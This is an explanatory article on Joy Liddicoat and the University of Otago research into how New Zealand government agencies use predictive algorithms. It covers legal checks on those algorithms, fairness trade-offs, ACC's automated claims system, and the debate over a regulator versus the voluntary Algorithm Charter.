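# Joy Liddicoat on AI, human rights and government algorithms in New Zealand

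## Joy Liddicoat's career and the Otago project on AI and law

Joy Liddicoat is a New Zealand barrister and solicitor who specialises in human rights and technology. She spent eight years as a Human Rights Commissioner and later held a senior post at the country's privacy regulator. She then joined a University of Otago research project, Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand. She and four colleagues examined how government agencies use algorithms, for instance to decide which visa applications need closer checking or to estimate which offenders will return to prison. The team asked what existing law requires of these agencies and who should oversee them.

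### A career in rights and internet governance

Liddicoat practised law for 16 years in the public, private and community sectors before serving as a Human Rights Commissioner from 2002 to 2010. Her University of Otago staff page, *Joy Liddicoat*, lists research on women's rights and national human rights institutions, and her leadership of the Commission's inquiry into discrimination against transgender people. The page dates the inquiry to 2010 but its report, *To Be Who I Am*, to 2008, so the earlier date is more plausible.

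In March 2011 she joined the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a global network of civil society groups that campaigns for affordable access to a free and open internet. She coordinated its campaign on internet rights until 2014, working with human rights defenders at the United Nations Human Rights Council. From 2011 to 2013 she also sat on a council that makes policy for ICANN, the body that coordinates the world's domain names. On 20 January 2015 she started as Assistant Commissioner at the privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Its announcement, *New assistant commissioner policy and operations*, described a new position leading investigations, policy and technology, and data sharing.

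Her longest association is with InternetNZ, the membership organisation responsible for the .nz domain. She joined the committee that oversaw .nz in October 2007. Members elected her Vice President in August 2014, according to InternetNZ's *Joy Liddicoat elected Vice President* (2014). The organisation's farewell notice ten years later gives the year as 2013, but the 2014 announcement is better evidence because it was made at the time. Members elected her President on 29 July 2021. In *Thoughts from our new President*, Liddicoat (2021) noted that she was the first woman in the role and wrote that New Zealand still had "a long way to go" in protecting rights and freedoms online.

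She stepped down at the annual meeting of 25 July 2024. InternetNZ wished her "a lot more outdoor adventures" in its *2024 Council election announcements* (2024), the last dated item in her public record. Wristers' *Joy Liddicoat*, a bookseller's undated biography, describes her as a research affiliate of Otago's law faculty. It must predate July 2021 because it also calls her Vice President of InternetNZ.

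### Her writing on the internet before AI

The APC campaign had the slogan "Internet Rights are Human Rights", and Liddicoat worked from that premise in her papers of the time. Her 2011 issue paper, *Human Rights Online: New Issues and Threats*, surveyed the problems facing activists. According to APC's summary, censorship and surveillance were increasing, even in democratic countries, and threatened the work and lives of human rights defenders. APC therefore called for human rights to be the only theme of the 2012 Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy.

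Liddicoat (2012) wrote more about what the technology had made possible in a companion paper, *Freedom of Expression, Freedom of Association and Democracy*. She called the links between communications technology, human rights and democratisation apparently undeniable. Her examples included the Philippines in 2001, where text messages directed 700,000 demonstrators to a protest that helped bring down President Estrada, and the civil society groups that used mobile phones to monitor elections in Kenya, Belarus and Ukraine. On this account, people can organise through the same networks that governments censor and watch. The threat to rights therefore comes from how states and companies run the networks, and banning or avoiding the technology would not solve it.

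Liddicoat's *Human Rights and the Internet* (2011) set out definitions for lawyers and discussed the United Nations Human Rights Committee's review of General Comment 34, its guidance on freedom of expression. In 2012 she and Avri Doria, a specialist in internet governance, wrote *Human Rights and Internet Protocols* for APC and the Internet Society. It compared the processes and principles behind protocols, the technical rules by which computers exchange data, with those behind human rights. Protocols shape what people can do online, though engineers write them and most users never see them. Much the same is true of the algorithms that Liddicoat later studied at Otago.

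### The Otago project and who wrote what

The New Zealand Law Foundation funded the project, which was planned to run for three years. The New Zealand Law Society reported a grant of $400,000 at the launch, and the University of Otago (2019) later gave the figure as $432,217. Colin Gavaghan, of Otago's Centre for Law and Emerging Technologies, led the team. It included Alistair Knott from computer science, John Zerilli from philosophy, and James Maclaurin, who co-directed the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy. Liddicoat was the assistant research fellow.

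The researchers began with government. In *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, the report on phase 1, Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues (2019) explained that a government can change how its own departments work fairly easily, whereas many of the issues raised by Google or Facebook need international agreements. They thought private uses of AI were, if anything, more important than public ones. But companies and departments build their models with very similar techniques, so experience with the easier problem should help with the harder one.

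In the Phase 2 report, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs and Work in New Zealand*, Gavaghan, Knott and Maclaurin (2021) studied how employers use AI to hire, manage and monitor staff. They doubted that anyone could accurately predict how many workers AI would displace. Liddicoat is not an author of the report, so its conclusions can't be attributed to her, but the three thank her for "extensive research" and for organising their workshops in Oxford and Dunedin.

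Liddicoat is listed last of five authors on the phase 1 report. *The use of algorithms in the New Zealand public sector*, printed in the *New Zealand Law Journal* in February 2019, lists the same five on its first page, with Liddicoat first and Gavaghan second. Otago's repository lists only Gavaghan and Liddicoat (2019) for the article, and the name of the file deposited there includes just those two surnames and the words "Final Submitted 2018". Perhaps the two of them drafted the article and the others joined later, but a file name is thin evidence for that, and the printed page is the better guide to authorship. Liddicoat and several others also wrote *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, a book for general readers.

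Liddicoat's main writing on AI is co-authored. The sole-authored works on her Otago publication list date from 2007 to 2017, and none has AI in its title. The co-authored work shows which positions she was willing to put her name to, but not which of them began with her or whether she would have gone further alone. The university's press releases do not help either. When the University of Otago (2018) publicised the team's response to the government's review of algorithms, it quoted all four of her colleagues but not her. Given her career, she may have written the passages on privacy and discrimination, but that is a guess.

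### What counts as a predictive model

Anyone who wants to regulate AI in government must first decide which systems to include, and the term "artificial intelligence" is poorly suited to that purpose. New Zealand's AI Forum, an industry body, had defined it as "advanced digital technologies" that do what would require intelligence in a human. Gavaghan and colleagues asked how advanced a technology must be to count. Most people would exclude automatic doors and pocket calculators. The reason seems to be familiarity, since few of us could explain how either works.

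They settled on the predictive model: a tool, built from data on known cases, that estimates an unknown outcome from known facts. Their example is guessing a person's weight from their height. Start with a group of people for whom both measurements are available (the "training set") and plot each person as a point on a graph. Then find the straight line that fits the points with the least error. The line has the form

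weight = *a* + *b* × height

and training the model means finding the values of *a* and *b*. After that, anyone's height yields an estimate of their weight, even if nobody in the training set was exactly that tall. The estimate may be well off for a particular person, because height and weight are only loosely related. The unknown fact need not lie in the future either, in spite of the word "predictive". It only has to be something that the user cannot measure directly.

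A modern neural network does the same job with many more variables and a far more complicated function than a straight line. The definition therefore covers both current machine learning and statistical methods that governments have used for decades. One older tool is RoC*RoI, which psychologists at New Zealand's justice department developed in the mid-1990s. It uses simple statistics to estimate the probability that an offender will return to prison for a new offence within five years, based on facts the offender cannot change, such as age at first offending. Judges have seen its scores in pre-sentence reports, and the Parole Board has seen them too, so a person's liberty may depend partly on the result.

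Government officials used the term "operational algorithm" for an analytical process that makes, or materially informs, decisions with significant effects on individuals or groups. Unlike the Otago definition, which is based on method, this one is based on consequences, so some tools meet only one definition. For example, the police's Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool is a checkbox form whose answers add up to a risk score. It is an operational algorithm, but it is not a predictive model because nobody trained it on data.

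Gavaghan and colleagues knew about the gap. Before the 2017 election, the National Party proposed using that form to help select young offenders for "boot camps". The form doesn't ask about ethnicity, but many of its questions are proxies for it because the answers correlate with being Māori, so the camps seemed likely to hold a disproportionate number of Māori youth. A rule written only for AI would not have covered the form. The team still focused mainly on predictive models, but accepted that the same ethical problems extend well beyond them.

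### The 2018 stocktake

Until October 2018 the public knew little about how widely agencies used such tools, apart from a few cases journalists had uncovered. Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018), produced with the Department of Internal Affairs, was the first review across government. In June and July of that year, 14 agencies answered a standard set of questions about their own algorithms, and the review summarises their answers.

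Liddicoat and colleagues counted 32 algorithms across the 14 agencies. The stocktake has no total, but its appendix contains 33 titled entries, including one for a tool that the Accident Compensation Corporation, the state's injury insurer, only intended to add. The entries come from 11 agencies; the children's ministry, Oranga Tamariki, reported none. They range from tools that check passport photographs or match birth records to one that estimates the risk that a family violence perpetrator will offend again within two years.

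One entry covers a model that the Ministry of Social Development has used since 2012 to find school leavers at risk of long-term unemployment, based on facts such as their age, their school history and whether their parents receive a benefit. According to the web version, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm assessment report*, the top 10 percent are rated high risk, the next 10 percent medium, the next 20 percent low and the other 60 percent very low. The model refers everyone in the first three bands to providers, whose offer of help they can accept or refuse. A mistake may lead to an unnecessary phone call or leave someone who needed support unaware that help was available.

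The Stats NZ review excluded algorithms for research and policy development, on the ground that they have no direct or significant effect on people. It asked only for examples of "business rules", the simple programs that automate routine procedures. Liddicoat and colleagues accepted the focus but disagreed with part of the reasoning, because an algorithm that informs an important policy may affect a group without deciding anything about any one person. The review's list was also incomplete within its own scope. Gavaghan and colleagues identified two risk tools in the corrections system that were missing from it, an automated scale for sexual reoffending and a form that probation staff score by hand.

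The findings on transparency were mixed. Three-quarters of the agencies described their operational algorithms on their websites, but some of the descriptions were technical documents that lay readers could hardly follow, and they were hard to find without a fairly precise idea of what to look for. Checks for bias were weaker. Only a minority of agencies reported a formal process for considering an algorithm's limitations during development, and few regularly reviewed the algorithms already in use. Stats NZ saw a risk that spotting a problem would depend on the skills of whoever held a particular job.

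The review's most reassuring finding was that people "review and decide on almost all significant decisions", and that decisions made by a computer alone usually favoured the applicant. No agency described an automatic decision that went against someone on an important matter without human oversight. This is slightly at odds with the review's passage on Inland Revenue, which may automatically make unwelcome deductions from a person's bank account or wages to meet obligations such as child support. The department first gives the person a chance to settle the debt, and a review is available afterwards.

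The Otago team thought the stocktake's largest omission was accuracy. Maclaurin remarked that a list is very different from an audit. The agencies had said almost nothing about how often their algorithms were wrong, or whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups than on others, and without those figures nobody outside could judge whether a tool was fair. Liddicoat and colleagues nonetheless called the stocktake "timely and welcome" and strongly supported several of its proposals, including a centre of excellence to advise agencies and more attention to Māori perspectives when agencies develop algorithms. They were warier of its reliance on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or makes the final decision, because that person's presence can give false reassurance. They also wrote that the stocktake "barely refers to law at all", and noted that none of its recommendations would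 create or strengthen legal protections.

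## Checking a government algorithm against existing law and rights

When Liddicoat and colleagues wrote, New Zealand had no statute or regulation aimed at algorithmic decisions. They did not find this alarming in itself, since the country's statutes did not define "the Internet" either. General law on public decisions, official information, discrimination and privacy applied to agencies whatever tools they used. One can draw a set of checks from the 2019 report and the journal article. An agency could make these checks before relying on an algorithm, or a person could make them after receiving a bad decision. Both texts describe the law as it stood in early 2019.

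### Which tools to check

In 2007 the police introduced a form called the Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool to help them manage the cases of young people at risk of offending. According to Gavaghan and colleagues, an external review in 2010 found that the form measured reliable indicators of reoffending, and it seemed well designed for that purpose. Using it to help decide who went to boot camp, as was proposed in 2017, was more troubling. A young person would have qualified by committing a serious offence, scoring highly on the form and having offended after an earlier spell in custody. But one part of the form covers the young person's friends and another covers family life, including violence at home, so a teenager might have been sent to camp partly because of what other people had done. Māori youth were also more likely to come from families that someone had reported to child welfare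 services, which is one reason the form's questions act as proxies for ethnicity.

The form's use had changed, although nobody had altered the form itself. The team called this "normative disconnection", a term from Roger Brownsword, who writes on law and technology. It occurs when people put a technology to a new use that the existing rules fit badly. In "descriptive disconnection", the technology itself changes, so a precise legal definition no longer covers it. Both are reasons to attach rules to the harm a tool may do. A rule that covered only automated tools might also encourage agencies to go back to scoring people by hand. Gavaghan and colleagues would keep technology-specific rules for problems that arise nowhere else, and would require agencies to repeat their checks whenever they find a new use for an old tool.

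### Legal authority for the decision

Parliament usually gives the power to make a decision to a particular official or body. The official may take advice, including from software, but must still make the decision. Handing the decision to someone else without statutory permission is improper delegation, and so is rubber-stamping someone else's view. An official can also unlawfully "fetter" a discretion by applying a policy or score so rigidly that no case could be an exception.

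Either fault can develop unintentionally, as staff who once treated a score as advice gradually come to rely on it alone. A person affected could then ask a court for judicial review, on the ground that the official had a closed mind or ignored something relevant. Liddicoat and colleagues noticed that an official who rejects a score favouring the applicant may also face a challenge. Agencies would be prudent to have staff record why they followed or departed from a score.

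An agency needs authority from Parliament to let a machine make the decision itself. The Courts Matters Bill contained what appeared to be New Zealand's first statutory scheme for this, covering arrangements to pay fines late or by instalments. A chief executive could approve an automated system only if it worked with "reasonable reliability" and anyone affected could have an authorised person review the result without undue delay. The agency also had to tell people about that right. (The 2019 report discusses the scheme as a bill but includes it as an Act in its list of statutes.) Liddicoat and colleagues thought the scheme was a useful model. They added that such a specific provision raises questions about agencies that automate decisions without one, even where the decisions benefit people.

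### Reasons a person can use

Under section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982, a person affected by a decision of a department or minister can ask for written reasons. The reasons must include the findings on material facts and, with a few exceptions, refer to the information on which those findings were based. No court had yet ruled on whether the section covers decisions made with algorithms, but the Otago team saw no reason why it would not.

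In *Re Vixen Digital Limited* (2003), the High Court held that reasons must allow a reviewing body to follow the thinking that led to the conclusion, and must help people with a stake in the matter predict what the law allows. The court also recognised a general public interest in understanding the standards applied. Almost no one could get this kind of explanation from a page of statistical coefficients.

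The 2018 stocktake suggested that agencies consider publishing their computer code. Liddicoat and colleagues accepted that outside experts might find errors in it. But code describes how a system treats everybody, while an applicant wants to know which facts counted against her and whether an appeal is worthwhile. The problem is worse with a deep neural network. Its developers can specify exactly how it learns, but the resulting computation is spread over so many numerical weights that even they cannot follow it.

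Gavaghan and colleagues proposed a more modest standard of explanation. A judge explains a ruling by naming the considerations and how much each one mattered, and is not expected to describe the brain processes behind it. Engineers can explain software in a similar way by training a second, simpler model to imitate the first on cases close to the one in dispute, then identifying which factors influenced the simpler model most. Because this explains only the simpler model, an agency would have to check that it matches the original.

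A 2018 privacy case suggests how a tribunal might approach such material. Dr Naidu had applied for specialist surgical training and asked the college for the information it held about him. He received a score sheet that used codes and didn't show the maximum for each score. The tribunal ordered the college to supply "the key" too. An agency cannot supply a key that its supplier keeps secret, so Gavaghan and colleagues recommended that agencies build their tools in-house or buy them on terms that permit disclosure.

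### Discrimination and proxies

The Bill of Rights Act 1990 and the Human Rights Act 1993 protect people from discrimination by government on grounds that include race, sex and age. A complainant must show that the agency treats her differently from people in a comparable situation on one of those grounds, and that the difference puts her at a material disadvantage. The agency may then try to justify the difference by showing that its purpose is important enough, that the measure is rationally connected to that purpose and limits the right no more than is reasonably necessary, and that the limit is in proportion to what it achieves. The Human Rights Act also covers indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral has an unequal effect, even if unintended.

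RoC*RoI, the reoffending score, shows why removing a variable from an algorithm may not stop it from discriminating. The score originally used ethnicity as an input, but in 2003 the Department of Corrections found that it could set the effect of ethnicity to zero and recalibrate the other variables without losing accuracy. Under the legal test, a variable that adds no accuracy is unnecessary and must be removed. But ethnicity added no accuracy only because the other inputs already carried the same information, so removing it may have changed people's scores very little. Emily Keddell, a social work researcher whom the report quotes, warned that the remaining variables, such as age at first offence and number of convictions, would still over-identify Māori as high risk. If police have watched one group more closely than another, its members will have longer records for the same conduct, and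 therefore higher scores.

Leaving a characteristic out can also do harm. Women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex may overstate the danger women pose. Liddicoat and colleagues therefore raised the option of including protected characteristics and analysing the results for direct and indirect discrimination, but did not claim to know which approach was best. The case for using ethnicity to test a tool for discrimination seems much stronger than the case for using it in the score, because an agency without ethnicity data cannot find out whether its tool treats Māori worse.

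According to the report, detailed analysis of bias in administrative and human rights law was not the project's focus. This is a gap, because "bias" has several meanings. A court reviewing an official's decision looks for a closed mind or a conflict of interest, and may order a new decision. In human rights law, bias concerns disadvantage on a prohibited ground, while a statistician may mean only that the sample was unrepresentative. A tool could pass one of these tests and fail another, and the team did not resolve how the tests and their remedies relate to each other.

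### When fairness measures conflict

Even the statistical meaning of fairness is disputed. Gavaghan and colleagues set out three definitions from the technical literature. "Anti-classification" forbids the use of protected characteristics or their proxies. "Classification parity" requires equal error rates across groups. "Calibration" is a separate requirement that a given score mean the same level of risk whichever group a person belongs to.

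Suppose an agency rates 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups, 60% of those it rates high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those it rates low risk, so the score is equally calibrated for both groups. But the agency rates 500 people high risk in group A and 200 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk, reoffended | 300 | 120 |
| Rated high risk, did not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
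| Rated low risk, reoffended | 100 | 160 |
| Rated low risk, did not reoffend | 400 | 640 |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 33% (200 of 600) | 11% (80 of 720) |

A person in group A who will never reoffend is three times as likely to get the damaging label as a similar person in group B. The cause is arithmetical. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the agency rates high risk. Then

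false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

Here *v* is 0.6 for both groups, but *p* is 0.40 in group A and 0.28 in group B. If *v* is the same, *p* differs and the score makes mistakes, the groups can have equal false positive rates only if *s* differs, which means the score misses a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other.

The agency could make the false positive rates equal. If it moved 200 typical low-risk people in group B into the high-risk category, 240 of that group's 720 non-reoffenders would be rated high-risk, which is 33%, the same as in group A. But a high-risk rating would then mean a 40% chance of reoffending in group B and 60% in group A, and another 160 people who would not reoffend would be rated high-risk. Better engineering cannot remove this choice. Gavaghan and colleagues asked agencies to decide which kind of fairness suits each use,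 which depends on what the rating does to people. False positives matter a great deal if a high rating leads to detention, but if it leads to an offer of help, the people the score misses may be the greater worry. The reoffending figures may themselves reflect uneven policing, in which case even the calibration is suspect.

### Privacy law, then and now

Privacy law applies whenever an algorithm uses information about an identifiable person. Under the Privacy Act 1993, which the Otago team analysed, an agency had to collect information for a clear and lawful purpose and could generally use it only for that purpose. It had to take reasonable steps to ensure the information was accurate and up to date before using it. People could ask to see what the agency held about them and to have it corrected.

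Predictive modelling fits badly with the first of these duties, because much of its value lies in finding new uses for old records. The Act allowed reuse for statistics and research, or in a form that did not identify anyone, so an agency could often train a model on past cases without asking the people concerned. But people in anonymous data may become identifiable as re-identification techniques improve. It was also unclear when an agency should delete a training set, since the data might always be useful again.

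The accuracy duty was stronger, at least in principle. In a 2010 case, the Privacy Commissioner found that a fully automated transfer of records between a debt collector and a credit reporter had breached this duty, and that someone needed to add a manual note to the record. But the complainant could not show that the breach had harmed her, and in most cases the Act required both a breach and harm.

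Risk scores raise a further problem because agencies infer them from other facts instead of collecting them from people. Gavaghan and colleagues found their legal status doubtful. They urged Parliament to consider giving inferred data the same protection as other personal information and creating a right to "reasonable inferences", an idea then under discussion in Europe. They also favoured considering a right to erasure like the one in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Liddicoat and colleagues thought it unclear how erasure would work for agencies that develop services with algorithms. Deleting a person's record does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

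Parliament has adopted little of this. The Ministry of Justice advised the committee considering a new privacy bill to leave automated decisions for later work. The resulting Privacy Act 2020, which replaced the 1993 Act that December, kept the duties described above, made agencies report serious privacy breaches and let the Commissioner issue compliance notices. It created no general right to erasure or to human review of automated decisions. The Biometric Processing Privacy Code, in force since November 2025, restricts some inferences that organisations draw from faces, voices and other bodily data. The Privacy Amendment Act 2025 matters more for predictive models, which often draw on records from several sources. Since 1 May 2026, an agency that obtains personal information from someone other than the person concerned must, with exceptions, take reasonable steps to tell that person. People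 may therefore learn of uses they previously could not discover.

### The human in the loop

Gavaghan and colleagues feared that the stocktake's assurances of human review might be "regulatory placebos". They drew on research on pilots, drivers and other operators of automated systems. Operators stop checking a system that is usually right, which is called automation complacency. They may also trust it over other information, including their own senses, which is called automation bias. Experts are as susceptible as novices, and training does little to help. The writer Virginia Eubanks found that child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were tempted to adjust their own estimates of risk to match a model's.

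Tools that are obviously bad do not have this effect, because nobody trusts them. The danger grows as a tool improves and, according to the team, recedes only when the tool becomes substantially better than the person supervising it. Tools that are good but below that level are therefore the hardest to supervise.

Two New Zealand Court of Appeal cases about supervising offenders after release show the limits of both actuarial models and human calculation. In *Belcher*, the court observed that an accident that left a man tetraplegic would presumably remove any risk of his reoffending, whatever his actuarial score. A model with no variable for such an injury could not account for it, though a person would see its relevance at once. In *R v Peta*, someone had made an error in a calculation that a computer should have done, and the court directed that only electronically scored results of that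 test be used as evidence in future.

Defenders of algorithms reply that people are opaque and biased too, and the Otago team had some sympathy with this. A loan officer may decide within seconds because of an applicant's clothes, then later give a respectable reason without knowing that it is false. Discretion also leaves room for favouritism, but removing it is not a sure remedy. A 2009 review for the Ministry of Justice found that attempts to curb police discretion in Britain had done little to reduce ethnic disparities in searches. The defenders' reply is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect transparency only from machines. It is a weaker excuse for a faulty model, because the model repeats the same mistake in every office that uses it, while prejudices vary from one official to another.

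The team suggested that officials form their own view before they look at the score, though it wanted more research on whether this works. Another solution is to let the machine handle, without human monitoring, whole subtasks that it performs better than people, while staff decide the rest themselves. Gavaghan and colleagues gave the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) as an example.

### The checks applied to accident claims

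ACC receives about two million injury claims a year, and until September 2018 its staff processed all of them manually. In the new system, which ACC (2018) described in a technical summary, one model estimates the probability that ACC would accept a claim. It relies mostly on the diagnosis and less on facts such as the delay in lodging the claim, the claimant's age and the past acceptance rate of the clinic or other provider. The system accepts claims that score above a threshold. For claims just below it, a second model estimates complexity, and the system accepts the simple, low-cost ones. It refers the rest to staff and cannot decline a claim itself.

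ACC regarded around 90% of claims as simple enough to automate, and by some measures it roughly reached that figure. An internal review from October 2019, which ACC (2022) released in response to an information request, found that the models accepted 90% of non-specialist claims, but that only about 60% of all claims went from lodgement to decision with no human step. ACC's *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience*, written when the agency signed the Algorithm Charter, gave a figure of 92% for "general cover claims". ACC's *Injury claim statistics* reported that the agency accepted 99% of new claims in 2025, and 65% of those within a minute. Decisions that quick are presumably automatic, but the statistics do not separate automated decisions from manual ones.

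The system does well at giving reasons. ACC chose logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, partly because staff can explain in plain language what raises or lowers a score. According to ACC's *Explaining your claim information*, claimants can see a log of the rules and scores that affected their own case, which is much closer to Dr Naidu's key than to published code. ACC disclosed less about the system as a whole. It refused the 2022 request for all its modelling rules and frameworks because collating them would take too much work, and supplied selected documents instead.

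On discrimination, ACC did roughly what Liddicoat and colleagues had in mind. It kept sex and ethnicity out of the models but used both to test them. The modelled acceptance rate was 97.5% for Māori and 97.7% for Europeans, and ACC found no observable correlation between the models' variables and either characteristic. These are good results, although a test on lodged claims cannot detect injured people who never claim. The use of age is harder to defend, because age is a protected ground and the model gives its lowest score for age to 20-year-olds. In its summary, ACC describes age as only mildly predictive because other variables pick up the same factors. By the reasoning applied to RoC*RoI, that is an argument for removing age, even if the only disadvantage is a longer wait.

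The models' accuracy looks excellent, but the routine checks cover only one kind of error. Before launch, ACC audited the main model both for claims it wrongly accepted and for claims it wrongly held back. The weekly checks after launch covered only claims that the models had marked as acceptable. By October 2019 staff had checked about 37,000 of these and found seven that ACC should have declined. These checks protect ACC's money, but a claimant has more to fear from a wrongful refusal, and only staff can refuse a claim. Checks on accepted claims cannot show whether a referral by the software makes staff more suspicious of a claim. ACC is aware of the general problem of automation bias, which its guidance for health providers, *Working with AI in healthcare* (2026), lists among the risks.

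The system's main safeguard is that it can accept claims but never decline them, and this safeguard applies only to this use. In November 2025, the public broadcaster RNZ reported a different use in *ACC's use of AI to help decide who gets help shocks advocate* (2025). The insurer was turning to AI to help decide which of about 25,000 long-term claimants should go back to work, while under instruction from its minister to reduce their number. ACC acknowledged that the plan could produce errors, according to RNZ's *ACC plans to get thousands of people off weekly compensation* (2025). Such an error could cost someone a weekly income, so the claims models' good record is no evidence that the new use is safe, and ACC would need to begin the checks again.

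## Choosing who oversees government algorithms

The rights described above help only if people use them, and Gavaghan and colleagues doubted that people would do so often enough. People may not know that an algorithm played a part in a decision about them, or may lack the time, money or expertise to challenge it. Even a right to demand human review would be of little use to most people unless agencies also had to tell them when a machine had made the decision.

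Individual complaints are also a poor way to discover unfairness between groups. In the worked example above, nobody in group A could tell from their own score that the group's false positive rate was three times group B's. Discovering this requires the results for everyone the agency rated, which only the agency has. Courts cannot easily solve this problem, because they rule on the case before them and a country as small as New Zealand produces few test cases. The Otago team therefore wanted to keep individual rights, and perhaps strengthen them, but also considered checks by the agencies themselves and oversight by a regulator, neither of which depends on a complaint.

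### Checks by the agencies themselves

The Ministry of Social Development had built the Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework with Tim Dare of the University of Auckland. It is an interactive questionnaire for staff who are designing a new algorithm. They must work out who would benefit and who might be harmed, whether they need personal information, and whether the algorithm would discriminate. Gavaghan and colleagues liked the timing, because a team that finds a problem at this stage can still change the design. The team's answers also record what it decided and why.

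They thought ministries should use such tools, but not rely on them alone. Nobody outside the ministry had yet reviewed the framework's results, and the public could not easily see what standards it set. Some harms also appear only once an algorithm is in use. A team can predict that an algorithm might deepen existing inequality, for instance, but has to study the results after launch to know how badly. An agency that has already paid for the algorithm may be reluctant to study them.

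### The proposed regulator

The team proposed adding a regulator to these internal checks. An agency that wanted to use a new predictive model, or use an old one in a new way, would first assess it internally. It would then send the regulator a report on the model's accuracy, transparency, and effects on privacy and human rights. If the regulator saw no new risks, or thought the agency was managing them, the agency could go ahead. Otherwise the regulator could demand more information, impose conditions or refuse permission, though the team presumed refusals would be rare.

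The agency would have to reassess the model after launch and report back every year or every three years. The regulator would also write best-practice guidelines, keep a register of the models and monitor their effects. Its annual public report would list each model's input and output variables, except where this would help people game the system.

New Zealand already had a Privacy Commissioner and a Human Rights Commission, and a House of Lords committee had concluded in 2018 that Britain should leave AI to its existing regulators. Gavaghan and colleagues replied that agencies would have to deal with several regulators, that the work could overload those regulators, and that none clearly had the expertise to test a model for accuracy or bias. These are good reasons to have one expert body, but an existing regulator could become that body by hiring the same experts, as the team accepted.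 Parliament had already assigned complaints about online harm to Netsafe, an existing non-profit, and could similarly assign oversight of algorithms to an existing body.

Chris Reed, who writes on technology law, had objected on different grounds, arguing that nobody can design a regulator for AI until AI's risks are at least partly known. The team thought this was a weak objection to a regulator for government's predictive models, because the models' main risks were already clear.

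The report said that government "should consider" a new, independent regulator, which was less definite than the University of Otago's publicity, which said the report had recommended one. The authors gave no detailed plan for the regulator's form, but they preferred a fairly "hard-edged" agency that could demand answers and refuse permission. They warned that it would need some way to monitor and enforce its decisions, but they named no penalty for a department that ignored a refusal. A fine would achieve little, since it would only move public money from one part of government to another.

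Three academics commented in the Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019. Amy Fletcher, a political scientist, welcomed the report and called for "robust regulation". Benjamin Liu, a commercial lawyer, did not want people to forget the benefits of AI, and gave the example of police in New Delhi, who had used facial recognition to find 3,000 missing children in four days.

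David Parry, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, was the most critical and thought the report understated the risks. He wanted a regulator like a medicines agency, with independent studies to prove that an algorithm works, monitoring of its outcomes and the power to stop its use. The Otago team had considered the same comparison, but in its scheme the government agency using the algorithm would supply its own accuracy rating. Parry's version is stricter and addresses the team's complaint that outsiders could not judge the accuracy of government tools. It would also cost more, so it makes most sense for decisions such as sending people to prison or removing children from their families.

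### From the draft charter to the final text

The government chose a voluntary commitment instead. In October 2019 the Minister of Statistics, James Shaw, launched a draft Algorithm Charter for agencies to sign, and the public had until 31 December to comment. Officials received 34 written submissions, 12 from individuals and 22 from organisations, according to data.govt.nz's *Consultation and submissions summary*. A charter was an important step forward according to 68% of the submissions, partly because nothing else like it existed. But 14 submissions said government would have to do more to earn people's trust.

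Ten submissions proposed a body to advise agencies or oversee the charter, though not all of them wanted a regulator. Some suggested a central list of algorithms and impact assessments, and others suggested a role for the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The University of Otago wanted a new regulatory body with almost the same functions as the one in the 2019 report.

The summary credits that submission only to the university. Its wording is so close to the report's that someone from the project probably contributed to it, but this doesn't show that Liddicoat did. She did not yet lead InternetNZ, so its submission can't be credited to her either. InternetNZ asked for independent review of agencies' algorithms and for guidance on a right to appeal automated decisions, with an agency funded to hear the appeals.

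Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network, made the strongest case against the whole approach in a joint submission with the University of Auckland. (Data sovereignty means Māori authority over data about Māori people and culture.) It thought a voluntary charter was "highly likely to fail" and would not protect Māori rights. It wanted regulation with accountability and redress, and Māori governance of data at every level. It warned that if the charter failed, Māori would suffer and people in general might become less willing to give the government good data.

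The final text, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), appeared in July 2020. Agencies that sign it make six commitments:

- **Transparency:** explain clearly how algorithms inform decisions.
- **Partnership:** build a Māori perspective into the development and use of algorithms, consistent with the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the Crown.
- **People:** consult those whom the algorithms affect.
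- **Data:** understand the data's limitations and manage bias.
- **Privacy, ethics and human rights:** have peers review algorithms regularly for unintended consequences.
- **Human oversight:** name a contact for inquiries, give people a way to challenge decisions and explain what part humans play.

The last commitment requires only an explanation of the human's role, not a human in the loop. This is better than a promise that someone will always sign off, given the Otago team's doubts about human reviewers.

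The charter lists the 2019 report among its foundational documents and refers readers to it for a discussion of predictive algorithms. Its approach to scope is also close to the report's. The charter's draft had covered only operational algorithms. The final version has no technical definition, on the grounds that a simple algorithm can do as much harm as a complex one. Instead, each agency uses a matrix to rate its algorithms by the likelihood of an unintended harm (improbable, occasional or probable) and its impact (low, moderate or high). The agency "could" apply the charter if the resulting risk is low, "should" if it is moderate and "must" if it is high.

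This is a sensible way to avoid paperwork for trivial programs, but the agency rates itself, and the rating determines whether the commitments bind it. An agency that underestimates a risk therefore avoids the peer review that might reveal the mistake. Under the Otago proposal, the regulator would have seen the agency's assessment and could have disagreed. The charter has no such check and no penalty. It also states that it "cannot fully address" Māori data sovereignty, which was one of Te Mana Raraunga's main concerns.

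### The charter's record

The consultancy Taylor Fry examined the charter's first year in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). By then 27 agencies had signed, including more than half of all government departments. The reviewers interviewed 25 agencies and experts, sent questionnaires to others and read documents. Their terms of reference excluded the charter's text, its voluntary nature and its outcomes, so they could not test whether it had made any decision fairer.

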